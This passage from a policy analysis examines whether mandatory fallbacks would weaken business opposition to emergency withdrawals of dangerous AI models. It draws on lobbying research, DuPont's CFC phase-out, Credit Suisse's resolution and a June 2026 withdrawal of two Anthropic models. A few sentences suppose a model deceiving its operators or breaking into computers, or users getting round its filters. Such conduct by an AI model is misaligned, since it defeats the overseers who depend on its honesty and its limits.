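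The people a withdrawal protects are even less likely to organise than the shops. A dangerous model may expose millions to a small risk each, and few of them will hire a lobbyist. Officials could therefore hear mostly from opponents even if the withdrawal would do far more good than harm.

Requiring fallbacks could only reduce what the firms that organise stand to lose from withdrawal; it would not organise the public. The fallbacks with the most political value are therefore probably those of the few heaviest users. Requiring 10,000 shops to keep a fallback might benefit their customers, but most of those shops would not have lobbied anyway.

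Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or punish members individually. Doctors' associations, for example, attract members with publications, referrals and insurance. Banks and retailers already belong to trade associations for reasons unrelated to AI, so even the shops may have access to a lobbyist.

### What a withdrawal costs one firm

Let v be the daily value of the work that the AI does for a firm, and D the length of the withdrawal in days. As before, t is the time until the fallback takes over and q the share of the value that it then keeps. The firm loses everything for t days, and a share 1 − q for the remaining D − t days. Its loss is

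*v* × [*t* + (1 − *q*)(*D* − *t*)],

or simply *vD* if the withdrawal ends before the fallback is ready.

The figures in this example are invented. If the AI's work is worth €100,000 a day and the withdrawal lasts 18 days, a firm with no fallback loses €1.8 million. A firm whose fallback takes over after half a day and keeps 90 percent of the value loses 2.25 days' worth of work (0.5 + 0.1 × 17.5), or €225,000. The table also includes less favourable cases and a withdrawal that lasts 180 days.

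| Firm's situation | t (days) | q | Loss over 18 days | Loss over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | – | €1.8 million | €18 million |
| Exit plan that takes ten weeks to carry out | 70 | 0.9 | €1.8 million | €8.1 million |
| Tested fallback provider | 0.5 | 0.9 | €225,000 | €1.8 million |
| Same provider, but it can serve only 37.5% of requests | 0.5 | 0.34 | €1.2 million | €11.9 million |
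| Withdrawal covers the fallback too | – | – | €1.8 million | €18 million |
| Staff take over the same morning | 0 | 0.1 | €1.6 million | €16.2 million |

The fallback cuts the firm's loss by seven-eighths if it works as it did in the test. If the government also withdraws the fallback model, the firm loses the full €1.8 million. An exit plan that takes ten weeks to carry out doesn't help in an 18-day withdrawal either, even if it satisfies a supervisor.

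A firm will lobby if the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the cost of lobbying. Suppose lobbying costs €30,000 and raises the chance of stopping the withdrawal by 5 percentage points. Lobbying is then worthwhile if the withdrawal would cost the firm more than €600,000 (30,000 ÷ 0.05). The firms with no fallback or an overloaded one would therefore lobby. The firm with a tested fallback would not, unless it expected the withdrawal to last six months. Withdrawals without an end date are a harder case because even a small daily loss eventually adds up to a large one.

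Many firms would ask for a delay instead of trying to stop the withdrawal. A ten-week delay would let the firm with the slow exit plan finish its preparations, cutting its loss over the 18 days by €1.62 million, to €180,000. The firm with the tested fallback would save only €45,000, and would need only half a day's notice to do so. The main benefit of a tested fallback might therefore be that it removes reasons to ask for delay, which matters a lot if the model is dangerous now. A rule that produced only paper plans would leave many firms with a strong reason to ask for ten more weeks.

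The formula omits customers who leave for good, penalties for missed deadlines, injuries, and anything the firm gains from the withdrawal. A bank might be glad to lose a model that could leak its customers' data, once it can do so cheaply.

Political opposition depends on the loss that managers expect, which may differ from the real one. *Limiting Policy Backlash*, a political science article, traces some opposition to a perception that a policy will impose material losses. Managers who have watched the fallback run for several days have good reason to be calm. Managers who wrongly trust an untested plan may also be calm, but probably only until the first day of the withdrawal.

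### Evidence that switching costs affect lobbying

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether deployers with fallbacks lobby less than those without. The closest research is about subsidies, tariffs and climate policy, so applying it to AI is an inference.

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) provides the clearest theoretical support. It examines why governments struggle to end a policy once firms have adapted to it. In its model, a firm can work in either of two sectors and pays a switching cost each time it moves. A government policy favours one sector. A firm that has already moved there will pay more to keep the policy than a firm outside would pay to introduce it, by exactly twice the switching cost. This is because the outside firm would still have to pay to move in, while the inside firm has already done so and would have to pay again to move out if the policy ended.

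Suppose, for illustration, that a firm earns €5 million a year with an AI model and €3 million without it, and that starting or stopping use of the model costs €1 million. A firm that has not yet adopted the model would pay up to €1 million to have it available for the next year (5 − 1 − 3). A firm that has built its work around the model would pay up to €3 million to keep it for that year (5 + 1 − 3). If preparation reduces the switching cost to €100,000, the first firm would pay up to €1.9 million and the second up to €2.1 million.

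Lower switching costs remove the extra attachment a firm develops by adapting to the model, but the firm would still pay about €2 million to keep the model because it earns more with it than without it. Only a fallback that works nearly as well would reduce that amount. In terms of the earlier formula, a firm needs a high q as well as a short t.

Coate and Morris also assume that the official who decides wants both political contributions and greater total wealth for the country, which switching reduces. High switching costs therefore make the official more willing to keep the policy, so the firm can persuade the official with a smaller contribution. If this carries over to AI, fallbacks would weaken the case for keeping a dangerous model even if no firm changed its lobbying, because the official would have less economic damage to worry about. This may well be the stronger half of the argument,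 since it doesn't depend on how many firms lobby.

Norwegian data fit the theory's account of firms. In *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999) studied lobbying for subsidies in the 1980s, when Norway had oil money to spend. They judged how hard a firm's assets would be to put to another use by the firm's spending on research and by how difficult its workers would find it to change jobs. At firms with less adaptable assets, managers and workers' representatives were more likely to jointly approach parliament and the government. The pattern held after accounting for firm size and dependence on exports.

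A fine-tuned model, or a set of prompts that engineers have adjusted for months, is a similar asset if it works with only one provider. Preparing a fallback makes some of that investment reusable. But Alt and colleagues compared firms that already differed in adaptability. They did not observe firms lobbying less after a government made them more adaptable, and the case for mandatory fallbacks depends on that effect. The Norwegian firms also wanted subsidies, which are politically easier to ask for than permission to keep a product that the government has just called dangerous.

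### Firms that lose money and stay quiet

Large losses often produce little opposition, as the US-China trade war showed. *In the Middle* (Liu, Zhang and Vortherms, 2022) sampled 500 American-owned companies in China and recorded how they and their parent companies responded to the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. The tariffs hurt more than 63 percent of them. Only 23 percent voiced opposition through any of the channels the researchers tracked, 7 percent closed their Chinese subsidiary, and the other 70 percent did neither.

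Companies with larger investments in China were more likely to speak out, roughly as Olson would predict, but companies with more exposure to the tariffs were not, although the researchers had to estimate exposure from each company's industry.

The formula uses a single cost for lobbying, but Liu and colleagues distinguish its financial cost from its political cost. Submitting a public comment is almost free, but it can attract the press and annoy politicians. Membership of the US-China Business Council, an association of large companies, cost $30,000 a year and let a company lobby almost anonymously. Once a company is a member of such a body, raising one more issue costs it very little. A deployer with a good fallback might therefore still let its association complain about a €225,000 loss. Signing an open letter, such as the one about the American order of June 2026, costs even less.

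The political risk of opposing a withdrawal may already keep many deployers quiet. The White House presented the tariffs as a matter of national security, and both parties in Congress wanted to look tough on China. A government would probably describe an emergency withdrawal in similar terms, and few banks would want to defend a model that officials had linked to a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Fallbacks may therefore have less open opposition to reduce.

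Most companies that acted over the tariffs asked for exclusions for their own products and did little to oppose the trade war as a whole. Deployers could do the same after a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues recommended keeping access open for a short list of essential users, and a firm could lobby quietly for a place on that list. A working fallback would weaken its claim to need access, which helps the withdrawal but also gives the firm a reason not to build one. A legal duty to keep a fallback would at least remove that choice.

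*A Field Experiment on Business Opposition to the U.S.-China Trade War* reports an experiment in which randomly chosen managers at American firms received estimates of what the trade war was costing their industry and company. On the whole, firms that learned about their higher input costs became less likely to take political action against the trade war. This is further reason to doubt that reducing a firm's losses, as a working fallback would, will reliably reduce its opposition.

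Some opponents care about things other than money. *Limiting Policy Backlash* notes that people also mobilise when they believe a policy shows too little respect for their values. A software company may think the government has no right to switch off its tools, and even a fallback that works well probably won't change its mind.

### Whether a tested plan leads to deeper reliance

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effect on later politics. Supporters of mandatory fallbacks hope for feedback in which firms prepare, stop fearing withdrawal, and later allow one to happen. The policy could also have the opposite effect, because a bank with a tested fallback may feel safe giving AI more of its work, which would raise v.

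This matters little in a withdrawal that leaves the fallback working. The firm in the example loses an eighth of what it would lose without a fallback, so v would have to grow eightfold for the loss to return to €1.8 million. If v doubled, the loss would be €450,000, still too small for lobbying to pay.

In a class-wide withdrawal, the whole increase adds to the firm's loss. With v at €200,000 a day, the firm would lose €3.6 million over 18 days, twice as much as before. Mandatory fallbacks could therefore weaken firms' opposition to narrow withdrawals but strengthen it to broad ones.

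A firm that must test a fallback for every important use of AI has to pay for those tests, which makes each new use more expensive and partly answers the concern that the rule would increase reliance on AI. Firms are also adopting AI quickly without any such rule, so only the extra reliance it causes should count against it, and nobody knows how large that would be. A firm that also rehearses working without any comparable model would at least discover how dependent it has become.

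Patashnik and Zelizer, writing about President Obama's health and banking reforms, argue that a reform's power to change later politics is "contingent, conditional, and contested". A fallback mandate would probably gain some dependable supporters, such as companies that sell gateways or standby capacity. Those companies would have good reason to defend the mandate, but no particular reason to support withdrawing a dangerous model.

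### Companies that keep a large stake

A start-up may sell a single product built on one model, such as a legal assistant that it has fine-tuned and advertised under that model's name. Its q may be close to zero, because a substitute makes a noticeably different product, and its customers may not wait 18 days. The formula understates the loss because the start-up could go out of business. Requiring the start-up to write an exit plan would not create a good substitute.

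The provider also still has a reason to oppose withdrawal. Suppose 2,000 deployers each pay it €5,000 a day. Withdrawing everything it sells for 18 days costs it €180 million in revenue, however well its customers have prepared. If a tenth of them then stay with their fallback provider, it loses another €365 million over the following year. Good fallbacks make that second loss more likely. Investors in the provider share these losses, although those who also own part of a competitor recover some of the money.

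These companies are few and have a great deal at stake, so Olson would expect them to organise. Fallbacks could still deprive them of allies. In *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) collected data on public political activity for and against climate action in the United States. They found that most of the corporate opposition came from outside the highest-emitting industries, and they link this to how dependence on high emitters spreads through supply chains.

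If AI politics works similarly, a provider fighting a withdrawal would get much of its support from its customers and their customers. It has a better case if it can point to hospitals and small businesses in trouble than if it can point only to its own revenue. But Cory and colleagues counted opponents, and a few rich companies may have more influence than many worried ones. A mandate that covered only banks would also leave most of a provider's possible allies with the same reasons to oppose withdrawal.

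### Whether a good substitute makes withdrawal look pointless

A provider could argue against the withdrawal by pointing to its customers' working fallbacks. If a competitor's model can do 90 percent of a bank's work, it may also be able to do 90 percent of what worried the government. Withdrawing one model would then move users to another without making anyone much safer. The provider could cite the banks' own test results as evidence.

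Whether withdrawing one provider's model reduces the danger depends on the source of the danger. If thieves have stolen the model's weights, or users have found a way around its safeguards, or it deceives its operators, a competitor's model may assess loans equally well without having the same fault. If the danger comes from a general capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, a close substitute may well share it. Withdrawal could still be worthwhile if the model is clearly ahead of the others and the government needs a few months to prepare for the rest. Otherwise, the provider has a fair objection to withdrawing its model alone, but the same reasoning supports withdrawing the others too, which would leave the banks without their fallbacks.

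A deployer is best served by a fallback as capable as the original, but the safest fallback is often less capable. If a bank's fallback is a scorecard that keeps only half of the value, the provider can't make the argument that an equally capable fallback would allow, but the bank has a much stronger reason to object to withdrawal.

### Competitors who gain customers

A provider's competitors can gain customers from a withdrawal, and fallbacks increase that opportunity because customers can move at once. The competitors are also few enough to organise easily. They might support the withdrawal, or at least not help fight it, which could offset some of the provider's influence.

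Competitors' support would have limits. In the earlier illustration, they had room for only 15 of the 40 displaced units of work, so they could not profit from the rest without more machines. They may also worry that the government will use the same power against them next, especially if their own models are similar. Officials would have reason to discount a competitor's warnings about danger, since the competitor would gain even if the warnings were false. In a class-wide withdrawal, all the leading providers would lose, and only companies that sell weaker models, ordinary software or temporary staff would gain.

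A provider with its own safer model to sell is in a better position because it could keep many of its customers through the withdrawal. The makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, are the usual example of companies that came to accept restrictions on one product while they had another to offer.

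## What happened when other industries had substitutes or plans

The makers of CFCs eventually accepted restrictions, but only partly because they had a substitute. DuPont, the largest, knew of possible replacements in 1980 but opposed limits for several more years. It changed sides when it expected governments to act anyway and saw that it could earn more from the replacements. Large banks are a second test case, and a closer match to an emergency withdrawal because a bank can fail within days. By March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a detailed, rehearsed plan for the failure of Credit Suisse but chose not to use it.

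### DuPont's change of position

DuPont sold CFCs, under the name Freon, for use in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronic parts. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

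*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's position over the next 17 years. The table shows that position at each date alongside what the company could have sold instead.

| Date | DuPont's position on limits | State of its substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Opposed; wanted two or three more years of research | Nothing ready to replace CFCs in aerosols |
| 1980 | Opposed; helped to organise a lobby group | Several candidates, all too toxic or too expensive to sell |
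| Early 1980s | Wanted no new rules until the science was clearer | DuPont stopped funding the research |
| September 1986 | In favour of a worldwide limit | Could be available in volume in about five years |
| March 1988 | Would stop making CFCs altogether | Still in development |
| 1991 | In favour of a faster American phase-out | Some in production, others on the way |

An AI provider trying to avoid a withdrawal could use DuPont's early arguments about CFCs. DuPont promised to stop producing them if credible research showed a serious threat, and asked politicians to wait for that research. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

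Some of DuPont's customers gave up CFCs long before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using them in aerosols, and other large companies followed. They were responding to worried consumers, and their decisions put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. These companies could switch to other propellants, but when American regulators proposed to end nonessential aerosol uses, a DuPont spokesman complained that the schedule left the company without a short-term replacement to sell.

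Other users took longer to switch. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits beyond aerosols to uses for which the known substitutes were expensive. In response, DuPont helped to organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which included users as well as producers. The users who could switch cheaply did so and some of the others joined the opposition, which roughly fits the case for fallbacks. But consumers had also put much more pressure on aerosol makers, so the substitutes may not explain the whole difference.

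The political pressure then faded. Scientists lowered their estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new limits. The pressure returned in 1985, when British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and found that growing production would cause significant losses of ozone in almost every scenario they tried. The environmental manager of its Freon business believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

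In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions, while maintaining that current levels posed no immediate danger. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC production by 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused to halt production, but he reversed the decision three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen over populated areas.

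### Why users and producers accepted the phase-out

DuPont accepted limits partly because CFCs had become a poor business. The American ban on CFC aerosols had left producers with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by restricting CFCs.

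An AI provider with a safer model to sell is in a similar position. A deployer is more like a refrigerator manufacturer, which bought the chemical and had nothing to gain from the change. These manufacturers had less reason to resist than the price of the substitutes suggests. If CFCs made up 1 percent of a refrigerator's cost, a substitute at five to ten times the price would raise the refrigerator's cost by only 4 to 9 percent. Some users lost even less. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the food packaging industry agreed in April 1988 to give up CFCs. The industry's spokesman said that the substitutes would cost slightly more but that consumers would not notice.

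Users worried most about the timing. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, major users, who had been its political allies for years, feared they would be unable to service billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed the chemicals. An AI deployer whose fallback is not ready has the same complaint about timing.

Users also found substitutes that DuPont did not sell. Electronics firms had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Instead of waiting for a replacement chemical, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. An AI provider whose customers have good fallbacks could also lose business to substitutes it does not sell.

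DuPont supported limits on CFCs but not on its own substitutes for them. Some of these substitutes, the HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though much less. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that industry could not manage the transition without them. Congress limited them anyway. An AI provider that accepts the withdrawal of one model because it can sell another would probably fight as hard as DuPont did against the withdrawal of a whole class of models that included both.

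### Whether the substitutes or the rules came first

Scholars and campaigners disagree about what the substitutes contributed. Falkner (2005) objects to accounts in which governments led and industry followed, and argues that companies' technology choices shaped the rules. Maxwell and Briscoe also give the substitutes some of the credit, arguing that the switch was feasible because producers had identified several alternatives by the early 1980s.

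Others think companies developed substitutes because they expected regulation. *Du Pont*, a case study by critics of the company, says the company suspended its research once Reagan took office because it knew no political pressure was coming. DuPont's own account in 1986 was somewhat similar. It said that neither the market nor regulation had provided an incentive to bring the substitutes to market, and that five years would be enough if something did. *Clean Air Warrior*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that had sued the EPA, emphasises a settlement that required the agency to decide whether to restrict CFCs in the United States. American companies might then have been the only ones facing a ban, so the Reagan administration had a reason to want a treaty that bound their competitors too.

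The dates support the second explanation. DuPont had candidate substitutes in 1980 but still opposed limits, and it had done little work on them by the time it changed its mind. By 1986, however, the ozone hole was known and strict rules were likely. The substitutes probably still mattered. Without them, DuPont could not have said that five years would be enough, and governments would have been much more reluctant to restrict the chemical used to refrigerate food.

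It is also unclear how much regulation DuPont supported. Smith (1998) writes that between 1986 and 1988 it lobbied for a quick agreement and then for stricter commitments. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more reluctant company, which wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA wanted ten, and preferred a watered-down treaty to tougher American rules. NRDC recalls that the chemical industry was still fighting a phase-out. By the last two accounts, DuPont chose the milder of two restrictions, at least until 1988.

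Firms usually prepare substitutes after a restriction is proposed. A fallback mandate would make them prepare before anyone proposed to withdraw a particular model. DuPont worked on CFC substitutes when it felt threatened by regulation and stopped when the threat passed. A permanent duty might keep firms from stopping, but no government imposed one on CFC users, so the CFC case doesn't show whether firms that are ordered to prepare become less opposed to restrictions, as firms that prepare voluntarily do.

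### Exemptions and years of notice

The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer worked very well, but it took a long time. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99 percent of the world's production of these chemicals. The United States eventually set a deadline of the end of 1995 for ending CFC production, 21 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

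Even then, some uses could continue. In 1992 the countries in the Protocol agreed to exempt "essential" uses, the best known of which was asthma inhalers. A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society to function, and if no acceptable alternative was technically and economically feasible. Companies could make new CFCs for an essential use only if recycled or stored supplies were not enough.

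The exemption for CFCs in inhalers resembles the short list of essential users that O'Brien and colleagues recommended for AI, but it was safer. The damage from CFCs depended on the total amount released, so the small amount in inhalers did little harm. An exemption for AI would be similarly safe if the danger came from careless or malicious customers, because a provider could cut them off and continue to serve hospitals. But if the model itself were deceiving its operators or breaking into other computers, running it for one hospital might be nearly as dangerous as running it for everyone.

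The CFC case is therefore mostly evidence about planned exits. Refrigerator makers could redesign their products over several years, whereas customers of a withdrawn AI model may have only hours to switch. A possible substitute that needed five more years of work was enough to change DuPont's position, but a bank that has to assess loans tomorrow needs one that already works.

### What a bank resolution plan contains

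Banks are a better guide to sudden failure. In 2008 several governments rescued large banks because they feared the harm to everyone else if the banks collapsed. They then agreed on reforms meant to make such rescues unnecessary. In a resolution, an authority takes charge of a failing bank and keeps its vital services running, while shareholders and certain creditors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. A resolution plan describes how the authority would do this for a particular bank.

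Most plans for the largest banks rely mainly on a bail-in, in which the authority turns some of the bank's debt into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, of which 10 are bonds designed for this purpose. If it loses 8, its assets fall to 92 and it can no longer cover its debts. The authority cancels the existing shares and converts the special bonds into new ones. The debts fall to 85, so the bank has 7 more than it owes, and the former bondholders own it. Depositors keep their money and can still use their accounts.

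In Switzerland, the Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) writes the plan, which typically begins with replacing the bank's managers. The plan must also cover valuing the bank quickly, arranging emergency loans from the central bank, and keeping payments and other essential services running. Foreign authorities must recognise the measures, because a global bank has subsidiaries and bondholders in many countries. Afterwards, the bank needs a restructuring that persuades customers to stay. Large Swiss banks must also write two plans of their own, one for recovering before FINMA intervenes and one for keeping essential Swiss services going if the bank is about to become insolvent.

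### Whether investors stopped expecting rescues

A resolution plan is supposed to change what people expect as well as what happens. If lenders believe the government will rescue a large bank, they charge it less interest because they don't expect to lose their money. Economists call this a funding advantage and use it as a rough measure of how strongly investors expect a rescue. AI deployers could likewise expect a widely used model to be rescued and decide paying for a fallback is a waste.

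The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, examined whether the reforms had worked. Its 2020 consultation draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms*, found that large banks' funding advantages had declined since 2012 but were still at least as large as before the 2008 crisis. They tended to be smaller in places that had carried out more of the reforms. Credit rating agencies in several countries no longer assumed that the government would step in, although they did not rule it out. Investors had also begun to charge more for the kinds of debt that a bail-in would hit first.

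The Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded in its final report (2021) that resolution had become more credible. The FSB acknowledged that the evidence was indirect, because authorities had resolved few banks in the previous decade. Low interest rates and other reforms had also affected borrowing costs, and costs before 2008 are a doubtful benchmark because they may not have reflected the real risks. In his response, *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (2021), the economist Martin Hellwig argued that important gaps remained. These included cross-border banks, funding during a resolution and the politics of ordering one, all of which came up at Credit Suisse in 2023.

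### Why the Swiss authorities chose a merger for Credit Suisse

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, gave Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning in a study of the period before the bank's rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). In November 2022, after customers had begun withdrawing huge sums, FINMA also rehearsed valuing the bank with current data, and British and American authorities took part. By March 2023, FINMA could have carried out a resolution at five days' notice.

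On Wednesday, March 15, 2023, shortly after several American banks had failed, a large shareholder in Credit Suisse ruled out putting more money into the bank, and withdrawals accelerated. The authorities wanted a solution by Sunday evening, before the Asian markets opened. They considered resolution, nationalisation and a sale to UBS, the other big Swiss bank. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) found that the resolution was ready to go ahead that Sunday. It would have left Credit Suisse with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators usually require.

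In March 2023 the Swiss authorities chose to merge Credit Suisse with UBS rather than put it through resolution. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion Swiss francs, whereas a resolution would have left them with nothing. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered very large loans. UBS gave up the guarantee in August, so it cost taxpayers nothing, but nobody could be sure of that in March.

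*The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), which the Swiss finance ministry commissioned from the Expert Group on Banking Stability, describes the authorities' worries about a bail-in. It would have imposed losses on the holders of 57 billion francs of bonds while markets were already nervous, and investors might then have sold other banks' bonds. Some of the bondholders were American, so converting the bonds into shares needed an exemption from US securities law, and the American regulator does not confirm such exemptions in advance. Customers had also left because they no longer trusted the people running the bank. FINMA's chief executive doubted that new capital would bring them back quickly, whereas a takeover by UBS could reassure them at once.

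Most of the people the Expert Group interviewed thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably less serious than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did, although the group considered the authorities' view defensible. It also suggested that the authorities were probably more cautious because nobody had ever resolved a global bank. Even a well-rehearsed plan has this disadvantage if the emergency it covers has never happened.

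The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) praised the November rehearsal but criticised the authorities for discussing its outcome only in a coordinating committee, and not in the committee above it, which included the finance minister and the head of the central bank. The government had also been slow to create a public guarantee for emergency loans to a bank in resolution. FINMA and the central bank had wanted one by 2018, but the government did not introduce it until March 2023, when it had to use an emergency decree.

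The FSB concluded that the episode showed the international framework was sound, because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. That conclusion is generous, and the FSB wrote the framework itself. Still, the plan had some value. FINMA would have carried out the resolution if the merger talks had failed, and its chief executive said in a FINMA statement (2023) that the authorities had options that did not exist ten years earlier. The authorities rejected some of UBS's conditions, which was presumably easier with an alternative ready.

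The Swiss case is a warning that good fallbacks might stop deployers from objecting to the withdrawal of an AI model without making officials willing to order it. Officials might still fear consequences that no single firm's plan covers. They would probably look for something milder first, such as new restrictions on the model or a promise from its developer. AI services run continuously, so officials would also have less time than the Swiss, who could work through a weekend while the markets were closed.

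If a government backs away from a plan once, its next plan may be less believable. Several people told the Expert Group that some foreign supervisors had become less confident that Switzerland would be able and willing to resolve UBS if it got into trouble. UBS is now the only global bank based in the country, so another rescue by a large Swiss competitor is impossible. If a government made plans to withdraw a dangerous AI model and then took a milder step, deployers could reasonably conclude that they would never need their fallbacks.

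American authorities, by contrast, resolved Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic that spring with far less planning. They had very little time and limited information about how to resolve the banks, but they didn't bail out the shareholders. At the first two they also protected deposits above the insured limit, to keep the panic from spreading. These banks were smaller and much less international than Credit Suisse, which made the decision easier. The Americans also had more practice, having closed hundreds of banks, mostly small ones, since 2008.

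## Who opposed the forced AI withdrawals of 2026

In June 2026, American officials forced Anthropic's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market within hours. Unlike the Swiss, they had no established procedure to follow. Their order made the models unavailable to ordinary customers for almost three weeks. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had told its contractors to stop using any Claude model.

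Most people who campaigned against the June order had other models that could do similar work. They objected mainly to the government's reasons and methods, which a fallback would not change. Ordinary business customers voiced concern about their dependence on American suppliers but seldom campaigned. This offers only limited support for fallbacks, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few firms had much to lose.

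### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair security flaws.

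Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

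Part of the disruption came from a missing identity check, because a provider that already knew which users were American could have kept serving them. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the government issues a similar order again, American deployers might keep their access, and foreign deployers would have to object without their support.

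| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| June 14 | Security leaders publish an open letter against the order |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress ask for the legal basis and the evidence |
| June 26 | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
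| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government's concerns went beyond the Amazon report. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

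Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the bypass was narrow, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a transparent and fair statutory process. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders had little basis for judging between them.

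Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. According to The Next Web (2026), its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed largely out of the talks. People close to the negotiations thought this had reduced friction. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations on an approved list. The arrangement resembled the short list of essential users that O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, except that the government chose the names. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, which gave the organisations on it a good reason to stay on good terms with him.

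By the time the department lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful to customers when it returned. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also offered government evaluators expanded early access to future models.

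### What customers lost

Opus 4.8 was also the natural fallback during the withdrawal, and many customers had been using it the week before. Such a firm might switch in minutes and keep close to 100 percent of the value. In this respect, the June 2026 withdrawal was about as mild as a deployer could hope for.

Many firms had no Fable 5 systems to switch to another provider. Forrester's *Total Recall* says many organisations had let staff test the model, but most large companies had not yet built it into their systems in any meaningful way. Gartner, another research firm, also judged that the immediate impact was limited because the model had been available for only three days.

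Other firms may have been more exposed than their managers realised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some companies' software automatically adopts a provider's latest model. Such a company could have moved to Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone deciding to, and lost it on the Friday. The firm also advised companies to check whether their fallback settings still sent requests to a forbidden model. It warned that moving work to Opus 4.8 might need a review because of promises to customers, data-handling rules or industry regulations. A bank that had already approved Opus 4.8 and kept the approval current would have had an advantage that weekend.

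Business people gave more dramatic accounts. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that the shutdown was an "operational shock" for Indian firms, whose teams lost access overnight. *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) reports that some British business owners described their disruption online. One founder wrote that the episode had taught him not to rely too heavily on AI and to have contingency plans. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, said more cautiously that firms dependent on a single model "may have experienced" disruption if they had planned to build Fable 5 into their work. Boost sells an alternative to American cloud services, so he would presumably have mentioned any large, well-documented loss he knew of.

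There seem to be no published figures on deployers' losses. The closest data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to several hundred models from different companies. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Traffic rose from about 29 trillion tokens in the week of the launch and shutdown to about 32 trillion the following week and then held steady, so developers as a group evidently kept working.

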